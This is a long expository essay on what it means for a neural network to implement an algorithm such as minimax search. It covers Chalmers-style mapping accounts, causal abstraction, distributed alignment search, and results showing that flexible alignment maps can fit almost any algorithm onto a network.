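Even a correct list of parts may not describe an algorithm very well. Brown points out that a combinatorial automaton can perform any computation in a single step, because its rules can be as complicated as we like. For example, one automaton for the two-move game has a single item, the move, and a rule that lists the answer for all sixteen positions. A network can implement this automaton without evaluating anything. A researcher who claims that a network implements minimax therefore has to specify an automaton that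 includes the intermediate values and the simple rules connecting them.

Sprevak objects that the list also hides differences between kinds of parts. A Turing machine has a head, which controls what happens next, and a tape, which holds the data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head must pass every square in between. Chalmers translates the machine into a combinatorial automaton by putting the head and all the squares on one list. But the list doesn't mark some items as control and others as data, and a rule can depend directly on any item. Sprevak thinks adding these distinctions back might work for Turing machines, but other types of computer would need different and sometimes incompatible additions.

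This affects claims about search because an ordinary search program applies the same evaluation routine to many candidates, whereas a combinatorial automaton can have a separate item and rule for each candidate's score. In the search-shaped network, for example, the left and right units do the same arithmetic, but each has its own weights, so an engineer could change how the network evaluates one move without affecting the other.

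### One system, several automata

Even if we could exclude every false case, a system might still implement several automata. Chalmers accepts this, and notes that a single computer can run two programs at once. Shagrir's example is more troubling because the same voltages in the same gates carry out two computations.

If we connect four of Shagrir's AND/OR gates in a row, they perform four ANDs at the higher voltage threshold and four ORs at the lower one. The threshold has to be the same for the whole row, so we can't interpret this row as alternating between AND and OR. But Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND at both thresholds. If we alternate the two types, the row performs AND, AND, AND, AND at the higher threshold and AND, OR, AND, OR at the lower one. Both computations have the same number of gates, so neither is a less detailed description of the other.

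In each of these readings, 1 stands for a continuous range of voltages, so none of them depends on strange groups of states. Every gate is also a separate part, and the rules hold for all inputs. Shagrir accepts Godfrey-Smith's requirement of physical similarity but says it doesn't affect his own construction.

Matthias Scheutz, another critic of the mapping account, limits the choice of groups differently. Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argued that matching physical states to computational ones couldn't overcome Putnam's theorem. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, then gave a new definition of implementation. As Shagrir explains it, an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, first determines how to group the physical states. The resulting automaton captures the system's whole causal structure, and the system implements only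 automata that are no more complex than that one. Shagrir replies that his gate still computes both AND and OR, because anything that fits its full description, which has three voltage levels, also fits the two simpler ones.

Scheutz also says that his definition can't distinguish between some systems that are bisimilar, meaning that each can match every step the other takes, even when their structures differ. A vending machine that records every coin and one that keeps a running total are bisimilar, so under his definition they would apparently be running the same computation.

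The search-shaped network also has more than one interpretation. The player described earlier, who only checks whether both endings on each side are wins, makes the same moves as minimax. If we interpret the left and right units as the results of the checks on their respective sides, the network implements this player's procedure as fully as it implements minimax. The two procedures are the same combinatorial automaton with different names for its parts, so the network's causal structure within the game gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

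The procedures would differ in a game that allowed draws. With two draws on the right and two losses on the left, minimax would go right, while the player who checks only for wins would go left. If we enter each draw as 0.5, both hidden units compute 0 and the network goes left. We would have to decide whether inputs that never occur in the original game count as evidence about what the network does in that game.

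### What changes for an artificial network?

Some of these difficulties are less serious for an artificial network than for a rock or a brain, because researchers know the network's units and weights and can set any activation to a chosen value. In the two-move game, sixteen runs show how the hidden units of the search-shaped network respond to every position. Four more runs, with the units set by hand, show how the move depends on B1 and B2. These twenty runs check every condition the automaton imposes. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, but researchers can still test counterfactuals on a sample.

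Testing is also easier because a trained network with fixed weights doesn't age. Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether every physical state that stands for one value of a part must work with every physical state of the other parts. Godfrey-Smith thinks this requirement is too strict for a system that changes over time, since a young part might not work with old ones. Aging isn't a problem when we combine activations from different runs of an artificial network with fixed weights.

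It is less clear what should replace Chalmers's physical regions. An activation's location on a chip does not matter, because software can move it elsewhere in memory without affecting the computation. Chalmers recognised this problem for ordinary computers with virtual memory. In *The Varieties of Computation*, his 2012 reply to critics, he admitted (as quoted by Schiller) that requiring separate regions came "at cost of ruling out some reasonable implementations". Sprevak adds the example of AM radio, in which several signals occupy the same space at different frequencies. He agrees that the parts must be independent but says nobody has yet explained what that independence means.

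We could treat each unit as a region, but a network may spread one value over many units or store several values in the same ones. For example, an engineer could add a layer to the search-shaped network that stores B1 + B2 in one unit and B1 − B2 in another. Neither unit holds B1 or B2, but a later layer could recover both by adding and subtracting. The added layer contains neither value if each region must be a single unit. We could instead let a region be any combination of activations from which we can recover the original values. The layer would then contain both, but we would regain much of the freedom that Chalmers introduced separate regions to remove.

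## How does causal abstraction test whether a network runs an algorithm?

Causal abstraction tests experimentally whether a network and an algorithm have matching causal structure. Researchers write both as causal models, make corresponding changes to each, and check whether the results still correspond. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory. Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to define implementation, in the spirit of Chalmers's idea that a system must mirror the causal structure of the computation.

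### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of others. As a causal model, minimax in the two-move game has seven variables: the four endings, B1, B2 and the move. The function for B1 is min(l1, l2), and the function for the move compares B1 with B2. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and each unit's arithmetic is the function for its activation. If no variable depends on itself, computing the functions in order gives each variable exactly one value. We write Run(M) for the full list of these values in a model M.

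An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. In position 1111, for example, B1 and B2 are both 1, so minimax goes left. If we set B1 to 0, B2 stays 1, so minimax goes right. We write M(i) for the model M after intervention i. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables to chosen values.

To set B1 to 0 inside a network, we would have to know which activations represent 0. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying the activations the network produces on another input. We run the model on this other input, called the source, and record the value of the chosen variable. Then we run the model on the original input, called the base, while holding that variable at the recorded value. We can work out the algorithm's result in advance, but we have to run the experiment to get the network's.

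### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Let L be the network and H the algorithm. An exact transformation is a pair of maps. The map τ converts a full list of the network's values into a full list of the algorithm's values, and ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. They must satisfy

τ(Run(L(i))) = Run(H(ω(i)))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and convert the result. On the right, we convert the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place. The maps may ignore some of the network's states and interventions, but every state of the algorithm, and every intervention we consider on it, must correspond to something in the network.

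An exact transformation can still read each of the algorithm's variables off the whole network at once. Constructive abstraction is stricter and gives each variable its own part of the network:

- Each variable X of the algorithm gets a cell, Π(X), which is a non-empty set of network variables. Cells do not overlap. Any network variables left over go into a separate cell that the algorithm ignores.
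- Each cell comes with a function, π(X), that converts the values in the cell into a value of X.

Together, the cells and functions determine τ and ω. For instance, an intervention on a whole cell becomes an intervention on the matching variable. If the resulting pair is an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any such alignment amounts to three operations: dropping the variables we ignore, merging each cell into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish.

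### The two-move game under intervention

We take 1111 as the base and 0100 as the source. Minimax goes left on the base. In the source, B1 is min(0, 1), which is 0. If we copy that value into the base, minimax compares 0 on the left with 1 on the right and goes right.

In the search-shaped network, the left unit is the cell for B1 and the right unit is the cell for B2. The left unit's activation is 0 on the source. When we copy that 0 into the base run, the right unit's activation is still 1, so the network goes right, as minimax predicts. The network's two units always equal B1 and B2, so it also matches minimax for all 256 combinations of base and source, whether we swap B1 or B2, and for the 4,096 combinations in which the two values come from different sources.

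For the lookup network, a natural cell for B1 consists of the four units for positions that begin with 11. All four are inactive on the source. If we copy their activations into the base run, the unit for 1111 becomes inactive, which leaves no hidden unit active. The network goes left because the three units that connect to the output are all inactive, but minimax goes right.

Choosing other units doesn't help, because only one unit is active at a time. This is also why no division into regions met Chalmers's conditions. To define the function for a cell, *Causal Abstraction* takes each pattern that the cell shows on some input and assigns it the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. Suppose B1 gets the four units above and B2 gets the other twelve. The cell for B2 is silent in both 1100 and 1111, but B2 is 0 in the first position and 1 in the second, so the function would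 have to give two different values for the same pattern, which no function can do.

The modified lookup network, which first copies the four input bits, passes this test as it passed Chalmers's. We assign the copies of l1 and l2 to the cell for B1 and put the sixteen position units in the cell that we ignore. Constructive abstraction therefore makes the test precise but doesn't exclude this kind of lookup table.

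### Re-describing the activations

Requiring separate sets of units can also exclude networks that compute the right values. For example, the search-shaped network could have an added layer that stores B1 + B2 in one unit and B1 − B2 in another, from which a later layer recovers B1 and B2.

On the base 1111, the sum unit holds 2 and the difference unit holds 0. On the source 0100, both hold 0. If we treat the sum unit as the cell for B1 and copy it from the source, both units hold 0, the later layer recovers 0 for both moves, and the network goes left. If we treat the difference unit as the cell for B1 instead, copying it changes nothing because it holds 0 on both inputs, so the network still goes left. Minimax goes right when its B1 is copied from the source, so both choices fail.

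We can instead convert the two activations back to B1 and B2 before making the swap. On the base, both are 1. We replace B1 with the source's value, 0, leave B2 at 1, and convert back to a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. When the network continues, it goes right. The conversion only rescales the activations and rotates the axes on which we measure them by 45 degrees, so it neither adds nor removes information.

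We call such an invertible re-description an alignment map and write it as φ. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) require a separate map for each layer, so that no map can mix activations from different stages of the computation. To swap B1, we apply φ to the layer's activations on the base and on the source, replace the base's coordinates for B1 with the source's, apply the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network.

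By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network as re-described by some alignment map from an agreed class. The definition doesn't specify the class, which might contain only rotations or every invertible function.

### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right alignment map in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

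1. Fix the algorithm and the variable to look for, such as B1 in minimax.
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that the variable will occupy after the rotation. These coordinates define a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activations.
3. Generate pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to compute the correct output after each swap.
4. Start with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair, rotate the network's activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
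5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, so that the network gives a higher probability to the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction on new pairs. This share is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

The rotation makes the search continuous. Without it, a researcher has to try groups of units one at a time, and there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues report that learning a rotation took about eight minutes for their smaller task.

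The method still leaves a lot to the researcher. Méloux and colleagues describe it as part of a strategy that first hypothesises an algorithm and then looks for a part of the network that matches it, so it can't find an algorithm that nobody thought of. The researcher also has to pick the number of coordinates, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too. Finding the right layer can mean repeating the procedure at many locations. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce that work by comparing the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with those of intervening at many places in the network.

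The training procedure checks only the final output. Sutter and colleagues note that it mostly ignores how the network's internal values map to the algorithm's, and that researchers treat a good match between outputs as sufficient evidence. High accuracy therefore means that, after a swap, the network usually gives the output the algorithm predicts. To conclude that the network computes B1, we also need to know how hard it was to reach that accuracy.

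### What a high score can hide

In the two-move game, it is surprisingly easy. Of the 256 combinations of base and source, only 24 should lead to a different move when we swap B1. The value of B1 can make a difference only if B2 is 1, which leaves four bases:

- Minimax goes right on 0011, 0111 and 1011. It switches to left if the source has B1 = 1, which is true of four sources. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.
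- Minimax goes left on 1111. It switches to right if the source has B1 = 0, which is true of twelve sources. That gives another 12 pairs.

In the other 232 pairs, the swap should leave the network's move unchanged. An alignment map whose swaps never change the output therefore scores 232 out of 256, or 90.6%.

The lookup network gets this score with the four-unit cell for B1, because none of those units connects to the output. No other set of its hidden units does better. Someone who saw only the score might think the network nearly implements minimax, even though the swap failed in every case where it should have had an effect.

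Even if we balance the two possible answers by sampling pairs so that minimax goes right after half of the swaps, a map that does nothing still scores 84.6%, because when the answer is "right", it was usually already "right" before the swap. It would be better to take half of the pairs from those in which the move should change, so that this map scores 50%, or to report those pairs separately, where it scores zero. The baseline also varies between variables, so the same accuracy means something different for B2 than for B1. For B2, the move should change in 72 pairs, so doing nothing scores 71.9%.

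Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a related problem in a small version of GPT-2, a language model they had fine-tuned to evaluate the formula "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each part is true half of the time. Distributed alignment search found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 0.78. To see which inputs the alignment worked on, the researchers linked two inputs whenever swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for groups in which nearly all pairs were linked.

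The inputs fell into two groups, one where "o1 and o2" was always false and one where it was always true. In the first group, the answer to the whole formula was o3, so a part of the network that tracked only o3 could be mistaken for one that computed the full answer. Swaps mostly worked within each group and failed between them, so the score of 0.78 averaged two very different situations. Li and colleagues used the split to improve their hypothesis by adding "o1 and o2" as a separate variable, and they found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network.

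A learned swap can also have too large an effect. A natural baseline is copying the entire state at the same location from the source, which requires no training. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that swapping a learned part of the state often moved the output further than copying all of it. In one small language model that judged movie reviews, swapping a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole input did.

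If we divide a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if others have opposing effects. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions whether or not they isolate the variable better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the map to match a target effect instead, most of the excess over the whole-state effect disappeared. Interchange-intervention accuracy can hide this problem because it records only which answer scores highest. Reports of a learned alignment should therefore include the result of copying the whole state, particularly at locations where doing so has no effect.

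### The hierarchical equality study

Researchers first tested distributed alignment search on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in only one. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

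*Causal Abstraction* gives an example, with three possible objects, of a hand-built network in which separate units hold the results of the two checks. Four units in the first hidden layer depend only on the first pair, and four others only on the second. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one result and 531,441 for swapping both from different sources. The network matches the algorithm on all of them.

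Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied three-layer networks that had learned the task from examples and represented objects as random vectors. The networks answered perfectly, even for vectors they hadn't seen in training. The researchers then tested three algorithms that solve the task. One computes both equalities. Another computes only the first equality and does the rest in a single step. The last stores only the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

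They compared learned rotations with two ways of matching variables to units. The first tried groups of neighbouring units, and the second replaced the best learned rotation with the closest map that only rearranges units or flips their signs. The table gives the best interchange-intervention accuracy in the first hidden layer.

| What the algorithm stores | Learned rotation | Groups of neighbouring units | Closest unit-by-unit map |
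|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The scoring problem affects this task less than the two-move game. Changing either equality always changes the answer, so if matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, a swap that does nothing scores only 50%. The result for both equalities is therefore strong evidence that a rotation gives control over the two intermediate values. The rotation also did not isolate the identity of the first object, although an algorithm that stores it would solve the task just as well.

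The researchers computed the published scores on the same pairs they used to train the rotation, but Sutter and colleagues found similar results for rotations when they repeated the experiment with a separate test set. In both studies, the accuracy for the equalities was much lower in the third layer. The network may have already combined the two values by then, but Sutter and colleagues found that the drop disappears with more flexible alignment maps.

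The evidence that no set of units would work is less complete. The search covered only neighbouring units, a tiny share of the possible groups. Sutter and colleagues instead added one unit at a time from anywhere in the layer, and this also generally did worse than a rotation. Neither study proves that a suitable set of units doesn't exist, but nobody has found one, and there is little reason to expect one, because training rewards a network for correct answers and not for keeping each intermediate value in its own units.

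Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method could produce a high score on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small networks, the learned rotation didn't raise the score. But the score rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer offers more directions to choose from. They concluded that the method cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but their result suggests that this is true only when the layer is small enough for the task.

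Another of their tests is directly relevant to the modified lookup network. After finding the subspace for the first equality, they trained a second rotation inside it to look for the identity of the first object. This second rotation scored 0.51, so the subspace seemed to encode whether the objects were equal but not which objects they were.

The same test gave a different result for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the algorithm's key variable is whether one word entails the other. A rotation found a subspace for this variable with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation could split that subspace into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between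 them.

The modified lookup network would fail in the same way. Its cell for B1 contains separate copies of l1 and l2, and we can swap one without the other. In the search-shaped network, the left unit has the same activation for 00, 01 and 10, so we can't recover the individual endings from it.

If we required variables to match individual units, we would have to conclude that the trained networks do not implement the equality algorithm, even though swapping their activations after a rotation changes their outputs exactly as the algorithm predicts. Units are one choice of axes for describing activations, and the network computes the same thing whichever axes we choose. An account of implementation for trained networks therefore has to allow some re-description of their activations.

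Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how much a simple map can do. Their circuit for the equality task has two intermediate variables. One holds whether the first pair matches, and the other holds the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step. Neither variable holds whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the two variables agree, so we can replace the final answer with a new variable that records whether they agree. This map is invertible, and after we apply it, the circuit passes every interchange intervention for the algorithm that checks both pairs separately. If we allow this map, the circuit implements that algorithm even though it never separately computes one of the algorithm's two intermediate values.

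## Can almost any network be mapped onto a search algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues allowed any alignment map, not just simple re-descriptions like the one for the equality circuit. They proved that, for almost any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes every interchange intervention on the network match the result of the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. By this standard, a network that always picks the best move would implement minimax, along with many procedures that involve no search.

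### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network choose that output without a tie.
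- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in layers that follow the order of the computation, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The second assumption, which the paper calls input-injectivity, serves the same purpose as Chalmers's input memory because it requires every input to leave its own trace in the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if we ignore rounding. Other networks may not, since ReLU can discard information. The third assumption can fail for a language model with a large vocabulary because the model may be unable to rank certain words first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

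The theorem requires the algorithm to solve the same task as the network, so it can't map a chess network onto a program that sorts cards. It also covers only values that arise from running the network on real inputs, though those runs may themselves include swaps. Researchers use the same kind of swap in practice.

### How the proof builds the map

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time and builds a separate map for each. In a layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, it works like this:

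1. List every hidden state (a full set of activations) that the layer can have before anyone makes a swap in it. These states come from all the possible inputs and from swaps in earlier layers.
2. Give each state new coordinates, chosen so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the whole state. There are always enough numbers to do this, because there are more real numbers than any list can hold. Since no layer loses information, the coordinate for B1 identifies the input and therefore determines B1.
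3. Find the combinations of coordinates that appear only after a swap in this layer. For each one, work out what the algorithm would output with the values that these coordinates stand for.
4. Match each of these combinations to a hidden state that is not on the first list and that makes the remaining layers give the algorithm's output. A small enough change to a hidden state doesn't alter which output wins, so there are more suitable states than combinations, and no two combinations have to share one.
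5. Pair up whatever is left over so that the map is invertible, then move on to the next layer.

The proof depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. The network's ordinary runs don't determine which activations should correspond to a mixed combination, so we can look up the algorithm's answer and pick activations that produce it. The proof also requires later layers to keep these new states distinct, which is a slightly stronger requirement than keeping different inputs distinct.

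Step 2 resembles the false implementation in which every part of a system records the contents of all the others. Chalmers could set that case aside because the records would soon need more space than the universe has. In the theorem, they need no extra space because the unlimited digits of one real number can hold a record of any length. A computer rounds its activations, so this particular map would not work on real hardware if the task had more inputs than a single activation has possible values.

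### A lookup table made to search

The lookup network for the two-move game satisfies all five assumptions, and a smaller version of the construction is enough to align the network with minimax. We label each hidden state with B1, B2 and the position, so the state for 1111 gets the label (1, 1, 1111). The position determines B1 and B2, so only 16 of the 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible labels occur in play, and the other 48 are free.

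We take 1111 as the base again and copy B1 from 0100. The label becomes (0, 1, 1111), which never occurs in play. Minimax goes right when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. We therefore match this label to a hidden state that makes the network go right, such as one with an activation of 2 in the unit for 0011 and 0 in every other unit. The swap now succeeds, whereas it failed earlier when we used the four units for positions that begin with 11.

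We treat the remaining free labels in the same way. Of the 48, 13 need a hidden state that makes the network go right, and 35 need one that makes it go left. The states must all be different, but we can use activations of 2, 3, 4 and so on in a single unit. Every swap now has the result that minimax predicts. To build the map, however, we had to compare B1 with B2 ourselves for each free label. The search is therefore in the map, since the lookup network never makes that comparison.

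The published construction has far more free labels. Each of the three coordinates (one for B1, one for B2 and one spare) identifies the whole hidden state, so each has 16 possible values. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 labels, of which 4,080 are free. In general, if a layer holds k variables and the task has N inputs, there are N^(k+1) labels, only N of which occur without a swap. For two variables and a million inputs, the map would have to contain nearly 10^18 answers.

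Free labels also let us align the lookup network with absurd algorithms. Suppose P is 1 if the player wins an odd number of the four endings, and 0 otherwise. Q equals P if the correct move is left and differs from P if it is right. An algorithm that computes P and Q from the position, then goes right if they differ, makes the same sixteen moves as minimax. There are 64 labels for P, Q and the position, and we can fill in the 48 free ones exactly as before. The lookup network then passes every test for this algorithm, even though counting wins is unnecessary for choosing the move.

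We don't have this freedom with the search-shaped network. Labeling its hidden states with B1 and B2 gives only four labels, and all of them occur in play, so we have nothing to fill in. For example, copying B1 from 0100 into 1111 gives (0, 1), which is the network's state when it plays 0011, and the network makes the comparison itself. We also can't map the network onto the algorithm that counts wins, because 0000 and 0100 produce the same hidden state but have different values of P. If we copy P from each of them into 0011, the algorithm goes right in one case and left in the other, while the network must do the same thing both times. The theorem doesn't apply here because the hidden layer merges sixteen positions into four states and has no spare unit.

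A mapping can have no free labels and still not be genuine. For example, we could label each hidden state of the lookup network with the left pair of bits and the right pair. All 16 labels occur in play, and copying the left pair from 0100 into 1111 gives 0111, where the lookup network goes right without any help. This map only decodes the position, as the modified lookup network did by copying its input bits. This shortcut doesn't work for the algorithm that counts wins. P is 1 in eight positions and Q in seven. If every combination of coordinates occurred in play, P and Q would both have to be 1 in 8 × 7 / 16 = 3.5 positions, which is impossible.

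### Maps that researchers have trained

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map on real networks, based on single units, rotations and reversible networks. A reversible network can be run backwards exactly, so it provides an invertible map that can be made as complicated as we like.

They began with the hierarchical equality task and networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. They trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on new ones. When the map was a reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, both for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the one that computes only the first. Rotations had done much worse in the third layer.

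They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still scored over 80% for the algorithm that computes both equalities, compared with about 50% for a swap that does nothing. These scores come from new inputs, so the learned maps can't be lists of stored answers like the map in the proof. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalise. In the main experiments, the map had ten layers and the network only three, so the map may have learned to compute the equalities itself.

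The third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1,280,000 samples, so the network had probably not lost the information. But training had pushed some states very close together. In the first layer, the closest states that agreed on both equalities were about 20 times closer than the closest states that disagreed, compared with a factor of about two for the inputs themselves. The map reached at most 55% accuracy on its own training data, but over 99% when it had only 1,000 examples to memorise, so it apparently lacked the capacity for the full task.

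Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn the maps that the theorem promises. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the maps for the other two algorithms were learnable, which makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity.

The same thing happened with language models. In the indirect object identification task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, stopping before the recipient's name. The model should complete it with "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They trained each map on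 a million swaps, exchanging half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

| Pythia model | Learns the task in training? | Alignment before training | Alignment after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | no | near-perfect | reduced |
| 70 million parameters | no | near-perfect | reduced |
| 160 million parameters | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| 410 million parameters | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |

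The two smallest models aligned better before training than after it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the models' activations concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. An eight-layer map aligned the largest model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training, even though the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. Simpler maps needed a more fully trained model to align well, and alignment under rotations followed the model's performance most closely.

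These maps can take a long time to train. For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, the error stayed flat for thousands of training steps and then suddenly dropped. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with five differently initialised versions of the largest model. One version learned the task, but they found no map that aligned it with the algorithm, which they attributed to poor tuning. A failed search for a map may therefore only mean that the researchers stopped too early.

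### Why a network that fails the task can still pass

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but untrained models and the smallest Pythia models don't. The proof needs this assumption only for runs without a swap, where the map doesn't affect the output, and interchange-intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap.

To see the effect, we again rewire the lookup network to choose the worse move. It now agrees with minimax in only ten of the sixteen positions, the ones where the two moves are equally good. We build the map from the published proof and swap B1 for all 256 combinations of base and source. In 240 of them, the base and source are different positions, so the swap produces a free label, which we can match to a hidden state that gives minimax's answer. In the other 16, the base and source are the same, so the network makes its own move, which is right ten times.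 The network therefore scores 250 out of 256, or 97.7%, as an implementation of minimax, even though it chooses the worse move whenever one is better.

When the inputs are sentences rather than sixteen positions, the base and source are almost never identical, so the map can influence the answer in nearly every scored run. The score on swapped runs should therefore appear next to the network's accuracy without swaps. That comparison would expose the rewired network and the untrained language models, but not the original lookup network, which plays perfectly.

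In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new, but the same names could appear in the map's training and test data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. After the model was trained, a reversible network still aligned it perfectly, and a rotation aligned it fairly well. This suggests that the map for the untrained model depended on the particular names in its training data, whereas the trained model treats names in a more uniform way that a map can use.

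Testing on new inputs can't settle the matter completely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that a second model could behave identically on every input tested but break the alignment on the next one. To rule this out, researchers need assumptions about what networks are like, and the commenter thinks they should spend more time working out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

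### When the right algorithm is known

The test with new names distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, but it doesn't show which of two algorithms a trained model uses. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. Two different algorithms always give the correct answer. One checks "first and middle both match" and "middle and last both match", then returns "true" if either holds. The other checks "middle matches" and "first or last matches", then returns "true" if both hold.

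They trained some networks to use the first algorithm by making swaps during training and adjusting the weights until the results matched the algorithm's. With single units or rotations as the map, the first algorithm scored almost perfectly in the layer they had trained, while the second scored about 75%. When they trained networks to use the second algorithm instead, it scored almost perfectly and the first scored about 65%. But with a reversible network as the map, the difference between the two algorithms' scores almost disappeared in both cases.

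This is stronger evidence than the results for untrained networks, which one could dismiss because such networks are an odd choice of subject. These networks solved the task, and the researchers knew which intermediate values the networks had been trained to hold, yet a flexible map still couldn't distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one. If someone reported that such a map had found minimax in a game-playing network, we would learn little beyond that the network plays well and retains information about the position.

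Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They argue that we can use even a contrived map to work out how to intervene on the network to get any result the algorithm predicts, and they think this control is enough for a minimal notion of implementation. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain a corresponding internal structure. Those results also put no limit on the mapping. In their view, the intuition that a network doesn't "really" run an algorithm is about whether the algorithm is a good explanation, and a good explanation should predict what the network does in new cases.

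This position is consistent, but it makes it very easy for a network to count as implementing an algorithm. The lookup network would implement minimax and also the algorithm that counts wins. The position also offers limited control, because we have to run the algorithm ourselves to build the map. Anyone who wants "this network runs search" to be informative has to add a condition, either on the map or on what the claim must predict.

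### Several answers without a complicated map

Even with simple maps, more than one algorithm can fit a network. Méloux and colleagues matched their tiny XOR network to two rival algorithms without using anything like a reversible network. They also tried the reverse approach, first looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found several circuits for the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

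*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is generally no unique alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm, so even the right algorithm may match more than one part of the network. Sometimes this is harmless, since a network may hold copies of a value in two places. It matters more when a researcher wants to edit the network, for example to replace the objective of a search. Two equally good maps may point to different activations, and changing one set may not have the same effect as changing the other.

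### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

A successful swap can mislead even when the map is a single straight direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. We can construct a case in the two-move game. Suppose a network chooses its moves by some route that we haven't found, and we examine two of its other units:

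- Unit u always equals B1, but it has no effect on the output.
- Unit d is 0 in every position. If it rose above 0 while B2 was 1, the network would go right, and if it fell below 0, the network would go left.

We make the swap along the diagonal on which u increases and d decreases by the same amount. On the base 1111, u is 1 and d is 0. On the source 0100, both are 0. When we replace the base's value along the diagonal with the source's, u and d both become 0.5. Since d is now above 0 and B2 is 1, the network goes right, as minimax predicts. If we copy a B1 of 1 into a position where it was 0, d falls to −0.5 and the network goes left, which also matches minimax. The network's move after the swap matches minimax for all 256 combinations of base and source.

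Yet neither unit helps to choose a move in ordinary play. Although unit u has the right information, it doesn't affect the output. Unit d does, but it never changes. The diagonal swap uses the information in u to change d. We can detect this by swapping only the part of the direction that affects the output. Here that part is d, which is 0 on both inputs, so the swap does nothing. Makelov and colleagues found that restricting the swap in this way removed the effect in their cases too, which they take as a good reason to doubt that such a direction explains the network's behaviour. They also describe these directions as in some sense a "necessity of linear algebra", so restricting maps to rotations doesn't exclude them.

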